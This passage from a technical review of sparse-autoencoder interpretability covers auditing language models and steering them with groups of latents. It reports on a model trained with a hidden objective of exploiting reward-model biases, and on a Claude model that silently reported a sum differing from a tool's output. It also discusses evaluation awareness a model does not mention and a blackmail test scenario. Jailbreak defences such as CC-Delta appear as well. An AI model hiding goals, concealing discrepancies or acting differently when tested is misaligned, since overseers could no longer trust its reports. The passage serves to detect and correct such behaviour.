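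Any one latent can flag a transcript here, so false positives add up. Anthropic had Claude sort the flagged transcripts into clusters and removed those in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. This filters out misleading activations, but it might also discard a lie told in a role-playing game. People reviewed the most worrying clusters. The review covered only flagged transcripts, so it couldn't show how many bad ones the latents had missed.

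Both audits thus examined many latents but mostly treated each as a separate signal. The Mythos researchers found that latents for forbidden actions encouraged those actions in some contexts, but in others discouraged them by making the wrongdoing more salient. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the card, moderate steering with such latents promoted the action, while stronger steering led to refusals. An auditor who suppressed such a latent could therefore make a model behave worse.

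### Describing a whole activation

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require choosing a latent. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both built from copies of the model under study. One turns a single activation vector into a few short paragraphs of text, and the other reconstructs the vector from that text. The two parts are trained together to make the reconstruction accurate. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variance, and the descriptions became more informative during training.

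Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the autoencoder to AI agents that were auditing a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the same hidden objective. To succeed, an agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting biases in reward models. In earlier work, agents with an SAE had succeeded only if its training data included the invented documents, so the researchers trained both the SAE and the autoencoder on general data. Agents with the autoencoder could find this root cause even without access to the model's training data. The SAE did not reliably help. It had latents for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

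This seems to contradict the replication on Llama, where one latent fired across many biases. But that latent had no clear meaning of its own, and the researchers already knew what connected the texts it fired on. The autoencoder also had an advantage because it was trained on the model under audit, which had itself been trained on the documents.

The descriptions can contain false details, such as the name of a king who isn't in the text. Broad themes are more reliable, especially if they recur over several tokens. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, a tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer in advance, and they mentioned deception only at the token where it gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used SAE latents to confirm that Claude had worked out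 the answer early. Some latents for numbers ending in 91 fired while it was still reading the problem.

An auditor still has to choose which layer and tokens to read. Versions trained on a later layer of the Haiku model mentioned specific biases but not reward models. In tests of evaluation awareness, the researchers read 50 random tokens from each answer. This detected awareness in more than 5% of answers on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those 10, Claude never mentioned being tested. But on a blackmail scenario, it detected awareness less often than Claude expressed it openly, because the sample often missed the few relevant tokens. Reading every token would take a lot of compute, since each description takes about 500 tokens to write.

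## Tests of reading and changing groups of latents

If several latents share a concept, an auditor can read, ablate or amplify them together without changing the dictionary. The main difficulty is deciding which latents belong in the group. Researchers have chosen them by co-firing, human judgement, comparisons of paired prompts and the similarity of their directions. Groups have mostly outperformed single latents, but few experiments rule out the possibility that they do so only because they change the activations more.

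### Modules of co-firing latents

Deng and colleagues searched for groups in Gemma 2 2B with prompts such as "The capital city of China is", preceded by three solved examples. In every layer, they used a dictionary of 16,384 latents and kept the five most active on each token. They linked two latents in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt's tokens correlated above 0.9. They then removed latents that fire on more than 1% of tokens in ordinary text, which are hard to interpret, and any latent left without a link. Each set of latents that was still connected became a candidate group, or component.

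Latents can easily reach this correlation on a short prompt. Two latents that fire only on the token "China" have a correlation of exactly 1, whatever they represent, because both are zero everywhere else. Deng and colleagues therefore used co-firing only to find candidate components, then tested each one by ablating it and measuring how much the model's next-token predictions changed. Usually only two or three components had a marked effect.

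Deng and colleagues had to work out by hand what these components represented. None of the components from prompts about Spain had a label that mentioned Spain, and some for the word "beautiful" included latents labelled as about Scotland. They conclude that a keyword search of the labels could not have found comparable groups consistently. For countries, they instead ablated each component and looked at what the model predicted. Without the China component, it named other capitals, such as Madrid and Warsaw. Without the component for capitals, it gave more weight to words such as "the" and "China". In the other two tasks, no single component had such a clear effect, so they merged several.

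Steering meant ablating the group of latents for one concept in the prompt and amplifying the group for another. In a question about the capital of China, replacing the China group with the Nigeria group should give "Abuja", and replacing the "capital" group with the "language" group should give "Chinese". The test questions were worded differently from the prompts used to find the groups. The table gives the share of attempts that produced the intended answer.

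| What the groups replaced | Country facts | Translation | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept (a country or a word) | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| The relation (such as capital or past tense) | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

The averages for verbs combine very different results. Steering towards "first letter" worked 81% of the time, but steering towards synonyms, antonyms or the past tense never did. Deng and colleagues point out that a word can have many synonyms, depending on context, so no fixed set of output words represents the relation. Some groups may also have been mislabelled, as single latents can be. When the group for "sink" replaced other verbs in the past-tense task, the model answered "sought" and "slid", which suggests that the group represented words beginning with "s" rather than the verb itself.

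The verb groups were also the least specific. Ablating them lowered accuracy on country facts from 100% to 73% and on translation to 64%. Ablating the country groups left accuracy on verbs at 100%.

### What the comparison with one latent measured

Deng and colleagues repeated the country task with one latent per concept or relation, choosing the latent whose ablation changed the model's predictions most. Single latents succeeded in 83% of attempts to replace the concept, 83% of attempts to replace the relation and 75% of attempts to replace both. The groups succeeded in 96%, 93% and 90%. One well-chosen latent was usually enough, but using a group prevented more than half of the failures.

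The researchers take this as evidence that groups of latents represent concepts jointly. However, the groups also covered more layers than the single latents did. The China group spans nearly the whole model, whereas the single latent is in one layer. A latent for China in layer 5 and another in layer 6 may respond to the same information as it passes through the model. Ablating both would then work better than ablating one, even if each layer's dictionary had a single, perfect latent for China.

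Splitting and absorption divide a concept among latents in the same dictionary, while the procedure links only latents from different dictionaries. Two latents from one layer can still join the same group if both are linked to the same latent in another dictionary, but the comparison doesn't separate their contribution from that of the extra layers. A control using only the best latent from each layer would separate the two. The edits also replaced the model's activations with reconstructions that left out the error term, and this omission could itself cause some disruption.

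### Human judgement and paired prompts

In SHIFT, a method from 2024, people decide which latents belong to the group. Its best-known use was on a classifier that was supposed to recognise professions but had learned to rely on gender. Attribution produced a list of latents that influenced the classifier, and a person marked the ones related to gender. According to *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors*, setting the gender latents to their average activation corrected how the classifier generalised. The method works only for latents that a person can recognise as relevant, and a person probably could not have recognised OpenAI's "provocative" latent that way.

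Paired prompts can replace human judgement. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) compare a harmful request with the same request inside a jailbreak. Their method, CC-Delta, uses only the tokens of the request, which appear in both prompts. For each latent, it takes the average activation on those tokens without the jailbreak and subtracts the average with it. The difference reflects how the jailbreak changes the model's representation of the request and leaves out latents that fire only on the jailbreak's own words.

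A statistical test then picks out latents whose activations shift consistently across 2,020 training pairs, with a correction for the tens of thousands of latents tested. CC-Delta ranks these by the size of the typical shift relative to its variability and keeps the top $n$. If $S$ is this group, $\Delta_i$ the average difference for latent $i$, $d_i$ its decoder direction and $\alpha$ the steering strength, the edit is

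$$x' = x + \alpha\sum_{i\in S}\Delta_i d_i .$$

Suppose a latent's average activation is 0.8 on plain requests and 0.3 inside jailbreaks. Its $\Delta_i$ is 0.5, so at $\alpha = 2$ the edit adds one unit of the latent's direction. This moves the activations back towards those for the plain request, which the model would normally refuse.

The researchers tested four chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They measured safety by how well the models resisted jailbreaks, and usefulness by knowledge, instruction following and fluency. On all four models, CC-Delta balanced safety and usefulness better than steering with the dense difference between average activations. The advantage was particularly clear for kinds of jailbreak absent from the training pairs. It also held against PAIR, in which an attacking model rewrites its prompt for up to twenty rounds in response to the target's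 answers. The main drawback was a decline in instruction following, roughly in line with the gain in safety.

Robust protection often required tens to hundreds of latents. Assogba and colleagues suggest that earlier attempts to steer refusal, including one by O'Brien and colleagues, had disappointing results because they used only a handful. Adding latents also makes the edit larger, which could explain part of the benefit. But Assogba and colleagues varied the strength and the number of latents separately, so they also tested small groups at higher strengths.

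How the latents were selected mattered more than the use of a dictionary. On Llama 3.1 8B, removing either token matching or the statistical test made the trade-off worse. Removing both made the model safe but nearly useless, much as ordinary dense steering did. Adding token matching to dense steering did not help, because stronger steering then no longer made the model safer.

### Choosing members and weights

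Adding more latents to a group does not always improve steering. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, ranked latents by how strongly they separate positive from negative examples and steered with the top 100 to 1,500. Success usually rose quickly as the group grew, then levelled off or fell. The highest-ranked latents also did not always make the best group. In each of 32 trials, they kept the top 50 of a group of 100 and filled the other 50 places at random from the next 100 latents. Some of these groups steered better than the original.

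They suspect feature splitting because some low-ranked latents had directions close to that of a dense probe for the behaviour. Their method starts with highly ranked latents and adds the ones with the most similar decoder directions, at reduced strength. This improved the average success rate in all 24 combinations of ranking method, task and model, typically by about 1 percentage point and at most by 4.5. The table compares the best groups with dense steering. "Conflicts" are cases where the prompt contradicts what the model has learned.

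| Success rate (%) | Llama 2 7B: conflicts | Llama 2 7B: sentiment | Llama 2 7B: detoxification | Gemma 2 2B: conflicts | Gemma 2 2B: sentiment | Gemma 2 2B: detoxification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38.1 | 38.2 | 62.8 | 41.1 | 38.5 | 62.5 |
| Dense difference between averages | 63.6 | 45.0 | 67.9 | 60.3 | 42.5 | 70.8 |
| Dense probe direction | 65.4 | 47.6 | 71.4 | 42.4 | 44.8 | 63.5 |
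| Best group, by rank alone | 70.0 | 65.6 | 80.8 | 59.8 | 50.0 | 73.8 |
| Best group, with neighbours | 71.3 | 66.9 | 85.3 | 60.1 | 50.5 | 75.5 |

The best groups beat both dense methods in five of the six columns. This comparison somewhat favours the groups, since each entry is the best of four ranking methods. On Llama's sentiment task, two of the four ranking methods did slightly worse than the probe direction before neighbours were added. Liu and colleagues did not test latents individually, so their results show that groups can be improved but not how much better a group works than its best latent alone.

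Ranking latents one by one has another drawback, which is that the top of the list may consist of near-duplicates. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, avoids this by choosing the members jointly. The starting point is how often each latent fires in two sets of text, one with the desired behaviour and one without. If latent $i$ fires with probability $p$ in the first set and $q$ in the second, the divergence between them is

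$$j_i = H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p)+H(q)}{2}, \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

This is how much information one observation of the latent gives about which set the text came from. A latent that fires on 60% of tokens in one set and 20% in the other gives about 0.12 bits, and one that fires equally often in both gives none.

The method estimates how steering would change the firing rates of all latents and looks for the edit that brings them closest to the target. At each step, it adds the latent that most reduces the remaining divergence, then recalculates every weight. A duplicate of a latent already in the group would barely reduce the divergence further, so the method is unlikely to add it. A separate limit excludes latents that would move the text too far from general language.

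In the main test, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a question about a given topic, and steering was meant to set the type of question, such as one about causes or alternatives. A language model judged whether each question was of the intended type. The best success rates were above 90% for four types and about 60–70% for the other three. Morise outperformed another way of weighting SAE latents on six of the seven types. Stronger steering made the questions less fluent, and fluency began to drop at lower strengths for questions about causes and evidence.

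### Latents that act together on the output

Researchers can also group latents by their effect on the model's output. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 2 2B on four tasks that depend on instructions or examples in the prompt. For each task, they selected latents that were active on at least 90% of the prompts the model answered correctly, then ablated the whole set at the final token. As a control, they ablated 20 random sets with the same number of latents and similar activity. The table gives the results for a TopK dictionary. Accuracy was 100% before ablation.

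| Task | Latents in the set | Accuracy without the set | Accuracy without a random set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the word that followed a pattern | 5 | 65% | 96% |
| Classifying a list by the words in it | 9 | 18% | 94% |
| Applying a rule about invented categories | 22 | 47% | 96% |
| Translating a word | 14 | 73% | 98% |

Ablating the chosen sets did far more damage than ablating random ones, so these latents matter to the task, and the damage does not simply come from ablating several active latents. The effect was weaker in a ReLU dictionary, where ablating 25 latents for the classification task left accuracy at 76.5%, compared with 93.4% for random sets. The researchers did not ablate each latent separately, and they note that some latents in a set may not be necessary.

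They then tested whether an individual latent always pushes the output in the same direction, which would let an auditor group latents by comparing these directions. They ablated each latent in up to 64 contexts and compared the resulting changes in the scores of all possible next tokens. Among latents linked to facts about cities and countries, only 25 of the 10,632 with enough data had one consistent direction. Many more had effects that varied within a few dimensions, but even this was rare among latents from the four prompt-based tasks.

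This makes sense for an operation such as copying, because a latent that helps to copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another must make a different word more likely each time. Hoang and colleagues therefore doubt that a fixed steering vector can control such operations. Deception may have the same problem, because the words that make a statement false depend on the question. Two latents could then contribute to the same kind of lie without having similar effects on the output, and an auditor who grouped latents by their average effects would separate them.

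### Three latents and matched controls

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) tested whether it matters which latents are in a group. They chose three latents in the small model Qwen3 1.7B, with labels about philosophy of mind, an AI's disclaimers about itself, and wonder at the cosmos. The latents' directions were nearly at right angles, so they were not duplicates. The researchers added or subtracted these directions while the model answered three personal questions and three practical ones, such as how to make tomato soup.

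Adding all three latents with a coefficient of 500 produced philosophical vocabulary in 32 of 36 practical answers. Adding the philosophy latent alone with the same coefficient produced it in none of 45. But three directions together make a longer vector than one. With a coefficient of 1,000, which makes the edit about as large as the one with three latents, the single latent produced such vocabulary in 25 of 45 answers. Well over half of the apparent advantage therefore came from the size of the edit. The answers also became very repetitive in both cases.

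Subtracting the three directions sometimes made the model keep the layout of a recipe but fill it with meaningless codes such as "Vc. 100+". An automatic check found this pattern in 7 of 72 answers. The researchers then formed five other groups of three, matched for the angles between directions and the size of the change. The model gave 72 answers with each group, and none of the 360 showed the pattern. Random directions of similar size produced it in 6 of 2,400 answers.

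This is good evidence that the effect depends on which latents are in the group, but it does not show that other groups are harmless. The matched groups caused looping or otherwise broken text in 8% to 54% of answers, compared with 4% for the original group. The check also detects only the specific codes that the original group produced, so it would miss answers that failed in another way. The evidence that three latents are needed is weaker than the evidence that the choice of latents matters, because the philosophy latent alone, at the larger coefficient, produced the pattern in 1 of 90 answers, and the 95% intervals for one latent and three overlap slightly.

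Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the three latents are jointly necessary for meaningful content, but their intervention doesn't quite test this. They subtracted a fixed amount of each direction on every token, whether or not the latent was active. If the wonder latent is inactive during a soup recipe, subtracting its direction pushes the activations to values they would never normally reach. Ablation would be a better test of necessity because it removes only what each latent contributes.

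### Twenty latents for medical hazards

Changing a group of latents can also fail to correct any of a model's errors. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 patient messages and asked it to identify those that needed action. It caught 65 of the 144 hazards and missed 79, although a dense probe could separate hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.98. The researchers then clamped the 20 latents most closely associated with hazards to their average activation on the hazards the model had caught. This corrected none of the 79 misses and disrupted none of the 65 correct answers. Doubling the clamped values made no difference, and neither did clamping random latents.

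Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. If the model represents the hazard in several places, altering 20 latents in one layer might well have no effect. But the edit may also have been too weak. They had trained their own dictionary on only 62,662 tokens, all from the 400 cases, and about 1,455 of its latents fired on each token, so setting 20 of them to ordinary values is a small change. Altering random latents also had no effect, which fits this explanation.

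Dense steering worked somewhat better. The researchers steered a later layer, using the difference between average activations in caught and missed cases. At a strength of 1, this corrected 5 misses and disrupted 5 correct answers, but at a strength of 10 it corrected 19 and disrupted 4. Testing the latents in the same layer and over a similar range of strengths would have made the comparison fairer.

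Scoring errors also inflated the number of misses. The researchers counted a hazard as caught only if the answer contained certain phrases, such as "call your doctor", so advice to contact the patient's doctor could count as a miss. A more flexible check reduced missed hazards from 79 to 39. The experiment is a warning that a group of latents can be strongly associated with a problem and still be useless for fixing it, but it is weak evidence against groups in general.

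### Unstable membership and side effects

Many of the choices that define a group are arbitrary. Deng and colleagues would have found larger components with a threshold of 0.8 instead of 0.9. They also combined components differently in each task. For verbs, they used a separate group for each pair of verb and relation because this gave the best steering results, so the results would probably be worse on new verbs. The size of a group also depends on the dictionary. For the task with invented rules, Hoang and colleagues used the same selection rule on two dictionaries and got 78 latents in a ReLU dictionary and 22 in a TopK one.

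This may not matter much for steering. The random groups in Liu and colleagues' experiment suggest that several sets of latents can steer a model similarly. CC-Delta's group also worked on jailbreaks it had not been chosen for. Reading a group is harder, because the active latents change with the wording of a prompt and co-firing groups can omit members, as Clarke and colleagues found.

Larger groups may also affect more concepts, but the side effects can grow more slowly than the intended effect. Suppose each of 25 latents has an intended effect of 1 and a side effect of 1, and that effects add up, as Mueller and colleagues found for pairs. If the side effects all point in unrelated directions, their combined size is $\sqrt{25} = 5$, while the intended effect is 25. If every latent has the same side effect, the combined side effect is also 25, so its ratio to the intended effect is no better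 than for a single latent.

Both patterns seem to occur. Changing the country groups barely affected other tasks, which fits unrelated or small side effects. Changing the verb groups damaged all three tasks, and CC-Delta consistently made models worse at following instructions. This loss suggests that many of CC-Delta's latents share a side effect, or that jailbreaks depend on the model's tendency to follow instructions. In the latter case, choosing better latents would not prevent the loss.

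### Groups and dense steering vectors

CC-Delta makes the same edit regardless of the latents' activations, so the sum in its formula is a fixed vector $v$ and the edit is $x' = x + v$. Assogba and colleagues point this out and treat it as an advantage, since a company could calculate $v$ once and run the model without the dictionary. The groups of Liu and colleagues, Morise, and Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also amount to fixed vectors. This raises the question of why steering would need latents at all.

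One answer is that the dictionary leads to a better vector. The ordinary difference between average activations includes everything that differs between two sets of prompts, such as length, format and topic. Choosing latents removes some of these differences, and comparisons on a total of six models across both studies mostly favour the filtered vector. But the dense methods in these tests had no comparable filter. Yoo and Skapars improved dense deception probes by keeping only a few principal components, and the same step might improve dense steering. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the advantage comes from SAE latents or from filtering in general.

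A researcher can also inspect the individual latents in a group. If one responds to question marks, the researcher can remove it before steering, whereas a dense vector has no separate latents to check. SHIFT depends entirely on this ability to inspect and remove latents. The benefit is smaller when the labels are as misleading as those Deng and colleagues found, or when the group has hundreds of latents.

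Ablating or clamping latents makes a change that depends on how active each latent is, so no fixed vector can reproduce it. The edits by Deng and colleagues and the ablations by Hoang and colleagues are therefore not equivalent to adding a dense steering vector. They still have the problem of absorption if the group leaves out the absorbing latent.

Almost all of these methods also need examples of the concept, just as a dense probe does. CC-Delta used about 2,000 pairs of prompts, Morise used 10,000 or more texts for each type of question, and even Deng and colleagues needed prompts they knew were about China. Of these methods, only searching labels or judging latents by hand would let an auditor who has no confirmed lies from a model build a group of deception latents.

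## Dictionaries trained to keep a concept together

Grouping latents after training depends on someone choosing the right ones. Researchers can instead change the training objective so that one unit of the dictionary is more likely to represent the whole concept. Depending on the design, that unit is either a single latent or a block of directions that switch on and off together.

### Nested dictionaries

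A Matryoshka SAE contains several dictionaries, one inside the other like Russian dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and require the first $m$ of them to reconstruct the activation vector without the rest, for several values of $m$. Apart from a small term that revives inactive latents, the loss is

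$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M} \Big\| x - b_{\mathrm{dec}} - \sum_{i \le m} z_i d_i \Big\|^2 .$$

In the main experiment, $M$ contained five dictionary sizes from 2,048 to 65,536, and the activation function was BatchTopK. Each unit of the dictionary is still a single latent, but training requires the early latents to be useful without the later ones.

To see why this discourages absorption, take a token that contains a general concept $p$ and a specific concept $c$, with directions of length 1 at right angles. Suppose the general latent is in the smallest dictionary and the specific one is only in the largest. If the general latent fires, the smallest dictionary reconstructs $p$ but not $c$, so its squared error is 1. If the specific latent absorbs $p$ and the general latent does not fire, that error rises to 2. In an ordinary SAE with a sparsity penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$, absorption would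 reduce the loss on this token by only about 0.06, far less than the extra error of 1 in the smallest dictionary.

This protects a general latent only from latents outside the smallest dictionary that contains it. If both latents are among the first 2,048, every dictionary contains both, and absorption incurs no extra penalty. The first latents also tend to represent concepts that reduce the error on many tokens. Deception may be too rare to be among them, and its latent would then have little protection from narrower latents for fraud or bluffing.

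Bussmann and colleagues tested Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active latents per token. The absorption rate for first letters was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per letter on average, while the ordinary one needed three. It explained slightly less of the variance (70% instead of 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 1,000 latents had a latent for female words that did not fire on "Lily", because "Lily" had its own latent. The Matryoshka SAE had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue" as well as one for female names that fired on both.

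Bussmann and colleagues report that Matryoshka SAEs also clearly beat six other designs on two tests of removing concepts. In one, which resembled SHIFT, they ablated gender latents to correct a profession classifier. In the other, they ablated the latents for one class and checked that classifiers for other classes still worked.

### What later tests of Matryoshka SAEs found

Preventing absorption in this way can cause a different problem. *Feature Hedging*, a study of narrow SAEs, explains that a dictionary with too few latents mixes correlated concepts into its latents. The inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE are narrow, so this can happen in them too. Suppose that 70 tokens contain only a general concept $p$, 30 contain both $p$ and a more specific concept $c$, and the smallest dictionary has one latent for all of them. The direction with the lowest reconstruction error is tilted about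 20 degrees from $p$ towards $c$. Steering with this latent would add 0.35 units of $c$ for every 0.94 units of $p$, even on tokens where $c$ does not belong.

Hedging and absorption push the encoder in opposite directions, so *Feature Hedging* (2025) proposes balancing them by adjusting the weights on the nested losses. In a toy model, the two errors nearly cancelled at the right balance. In language models, SAEs trained with a compound multiplier of about 0.75 on these losses outperformed both standard Matryoshka SAEs and ordinary SAEs on probing, splitting and one concept-removal test. According to the paper, no balance is likely to remove both errors completely.

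Later absorption scores are also worse than 0.05. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which adds a loss based on the order of tokens in a text, reports an average SAEBench absorption score of 0.22 for Matryoshka SAEs and 0.24 for its own design. Dalili and Mahdavi compared Matryoshka and TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small, using three dictionary sizes at three levels of sparsity, and the Matryoshka SAEs had more first-letter absorption in all nine combinations.

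These results don't refute the original ones, since the models, training settings and versions of the score differ. But they mean that an auditor can't assume a Matryoshka SAE has little absorption without measuring it. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* also concludes that nesting leaves some SAE faults in place, and adds a training method to reduce redundancy.

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) makes the hierarchy explicit by giving each high-level latent its own set of lower-level latents. In a text about Peyo, the creator of the Smurfs, a high-level latent for the sound "Pay" fired along with a lower-level latent for the token "Pey". This design had less first-letter absorption than a standard SAE and fewer redundant latents across languages.

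### Blocks of directions

A Matryoshka SAE still gives each latent a single direction, which is a poor fit for a multi-dimensional concept such as the days of the week. The subspace-aware SAE of Dalili and Mahdavi replaces the single direction with a block of $r$ directions. For block $k$, the encoder computes a list of $r$ numbers, $a_k = E_k x$, which may be negative. The SAE keeps the $s$ blocks with the longest $a_k$ and sets the others to zero. If $S$ is the set it keeps, training minimises the average of

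$$\Big\|x - \sum_{k\in S} D_k a_k\Big\|^2 + \lambda_{\dim}\sum_k \|D_kE_k\|_* ,$$

along with a term that revives inactive coordinates.

Suppose one block produces $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, and another produces $(4.5, 0)$, which has length 4.5. If only one block may be active, the SAE keeps the first and passes on both its numbers. The length of a block's output shows how strongly the concept is present, and the individual numbers show which value it has. So one block can fire on every weekday and still distinguish Monday from Thursday.

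The last term in the loss adjusts the number of dimensions each block uses. The nuclear norm $\|D_kE_k\|_*$ is the sum of the block's singular values, which measure how strongly it transmits each of its main directions. Training therefore weakens directions that do little to improve the reconstruction. It also discourages solutions in which two blocks share a concept, because the penalty would count the same dimensions twice. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that every optimal solution uses one block for the whole concept if a single concept spreads evenly over a sphere, only one block may fire, and the penalty is not too large. The proof doesn't cover activations that mix several concepts, as those of real models do.

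On synthetic data, the penalty only partly matched the blocks' dimensions to those of the concepts. Blocks representing one-dimensional concepts used 7.1 dimensions without the penalty and 4.2 with it, while those for eight-dimensional concepts went from 8.1 to 7.9. The blocks still kept large concepts together. A TopK SAE spread sixteen-dimensional concepts over 647 latents on average, whereas about two blocks of eight directions were enough to represent them. The blocks captured 83% of the variance in these concepts, compared with 47% for the TopK SAE, although the TopK SAE was more accurate on smaller concepts.

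### Absorption and steering with blocks

The main comparison used GPT-2 small and dictionaries with 24,576 directions, which the subspace-aware SAE grouped into 4,096 blocks of six. Besides first letters, Dalili and Mahdavi tested ten families of concepts, including weekdays, countries, colours and animals. The table gives average absorption scores, in percent, for 60, 120 and 240 active latents or block coordinates per token.

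| Dictionary | Letters, 60 | Letters, 120 | Letters, 240 | Families, 60 | Families, 120 | Families, 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 11.6 | 21.7 | 23.1 | 49.2 | 52.7 | 54.3 |
| BatchTopK | 9.1 | 25.3 | 32.4 | 48.8 | 55.2 | 65.9 |
| Matryoshka | 17.9 | 37.5 | 52.1 | 32.0 | 46.4 | 59.4 |
| Subspace-aware | 10.7 | 11.3 | 21.5 | 5.5 | 23.9 | 45.7 |

Blocks had the least absorption for families at every level of sparsity, but this test favours them because it compares a block of six directions with a single latent. For first letters, which the researchers scored by individual coordinates, blocks were clearly better only at a sparsity level of 120. Unlike the subspace-aware SAE, the ordinary dictionaries were trained on unnormalised activations and without learning-rate warmup, so the grouping may not explain the whole difference.

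A fairer test allowed each dictionary up to six directions per family and used a classifier to identify which member a text mentioned, such as the weekday. One block reached 86.2% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for the best ordinary dictionary. With up to 24 directions, the scores were 94.8% and 86.7%. Keeping the directions together therefore helps most when an auditor can look at only a few of them.

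The blocks reconstructed activations less well than the other dictionaries did. On a scale where the original activations score 100% and deleting them scores 0%, GPT-2's predictions scored 98.7% with blocks and at least 99.6% with the others. Language models were also worse at predicting when a block would fire from a written description of it (83.2%, against 86.3% to 88.4% for ordinary latents).

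Dalili and Mahdavi steered Mistral 7B with blocks for months and weekdays. The prompts repeated a sentence and stopped just before the name, as in "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". Removing the weekday block's directions at the earlier "Monday" lowered the total probability of weekday names from 90.0% to 45.2%, while removing other blocks left it at 88% or more. In prompts where weekdays were unlikely, adding the block's steering vector at twice its standard strength raised their probability from 5.0% to 80.1%, compared with at most 11.3% for the controls. The results for months were similar.

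The effect is specific to the block, but removing the block still left half the probability in place, possibly because other blocks also carry the concept. For the concept of months, the researchers selected eight blocks that responded to the month names, although two of them accounted for 67% of the total strength. The controls were other blocks and random directions, so the experiment doesn't show whether a block steers better than the best ordinary latent.

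### Smoothing directions over a graph

Graph-regularised SAEs are designed to make a model refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Yeon, Cinus and colleagues argue in *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* that refusal depends on structure distributed across the activation space, while the usual sparsity objective treats latents as independent. They build a graph linking neurons that are active together and smooth each decoder direction over it during training.

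The usual way to smooth a direction over a graph is to add a penalty such as

$$\sum_{u,v} A_{uv}(d_u-d_v)^2,$$

where $A_{uv}$ is the strength of the link between neurons $u$ and $v$, and $d_u$ is the direction's value for neuron $u$. If two neurons have a link of strength 1 and a direction has values 0.8 and 0.2 for them, the pair adds 0.36 to the penalty. Equal values of 0.5 add nothing. Training therefore favours directions that treat linked neurons alike.

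This graph links neurons, so it differs from the maps of latents that fire together. Smoothing spreads each latent's direction over related neurons, but that alone doesn't bring a concept's latents together. Yeon and colleagues instead steer with a bank of directions, and a controller with two gates regulates their use while the model runs. Because the bank is in practice used as a whole, successful steering would not establish that any one direction represents refusal.

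On Llama 3 8B, adding the graph to an otherwise identical bank and controller improved selective refusal by 16.8 points on HarmBench and 20.1 on JailbreakBench, another collection of harmful requests. The method kept unnecessary refusals low on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that look dangerous. Yeon and colleagues report better results than other steering methods and external filters, and similar benefits on Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4. The method remained effective against jailbreaks, including some by attackers who knew part of how the defence worked.

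The comparison on Llama isolates the contribution of the graph, since the bank and the gates are otherwise the same, but it doesn't measure the contribution of the controller. That would require comparing steering with and without the gates, for both the smoothed and the unsmoothed directions. The advantage over ungated steering methods may come largely from the controller, because a gate that prevents steering on most harmless prompts would reduce unnecessary refusals for almost any set of directions. Repeating the training with randomly rearranged links would show whether the graph's particular structure matters or whether any smoothing would help.

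### Latents that bundle several concepts

Keeping a concept together can conflict with the aim of having each latent represent only one concept. To look for latents that combine several concepts, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE used about four of its 2,304 meta-latents to reconstruct each direction.

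The direction for Albert Einstein divided into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The meta-latents for the Android operating system included ones for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the directions, so these lists are incomplete.

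Bundling and absorption can be two descriptions of the same latent. The Einstein direction includes a component for words starting with E, just as Chanin and colleagues found a component for words starting with S in the latent for "short". An auditor examining the Einstein latent sees several concepts in a single unit, while an auditor looking for words starting with E sees that concept spread over many latents.

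A smaller dictionary would bundle fewer concepts into single latents, but it would also miss more information. When Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 latents in the larger one had no close counterpart in the smaller. Adding such latents to the smaller dictionary usually improved its reconstruction, so they held information it lacked. The researchers conclude that no single size gives a complete list of indivisible concepts.

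Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, tries to reduce bundling during training. A meta-SAE trains alongside the main SAE and tries to reconstruct its decoder directions. The main SAE's loss then includes a penalty for directions that are easy to reconstruct:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SAE}} + \frac{\lambda_2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\left(-\frac{\|d_i-\hat d_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $\hat d_i$ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of direction $d_i$, and $n$ is the number of latents. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, a squared error of 0.1 gives a penalty term of 0.90, and a squared error of 1 gives 0.37. Training alternates between ten steps for the main SAE and five for the meta-SAE. The main SAE therefore keeps moving away from combinations that the meta-SAE has learned, but the method still treats a single latent as the unit.

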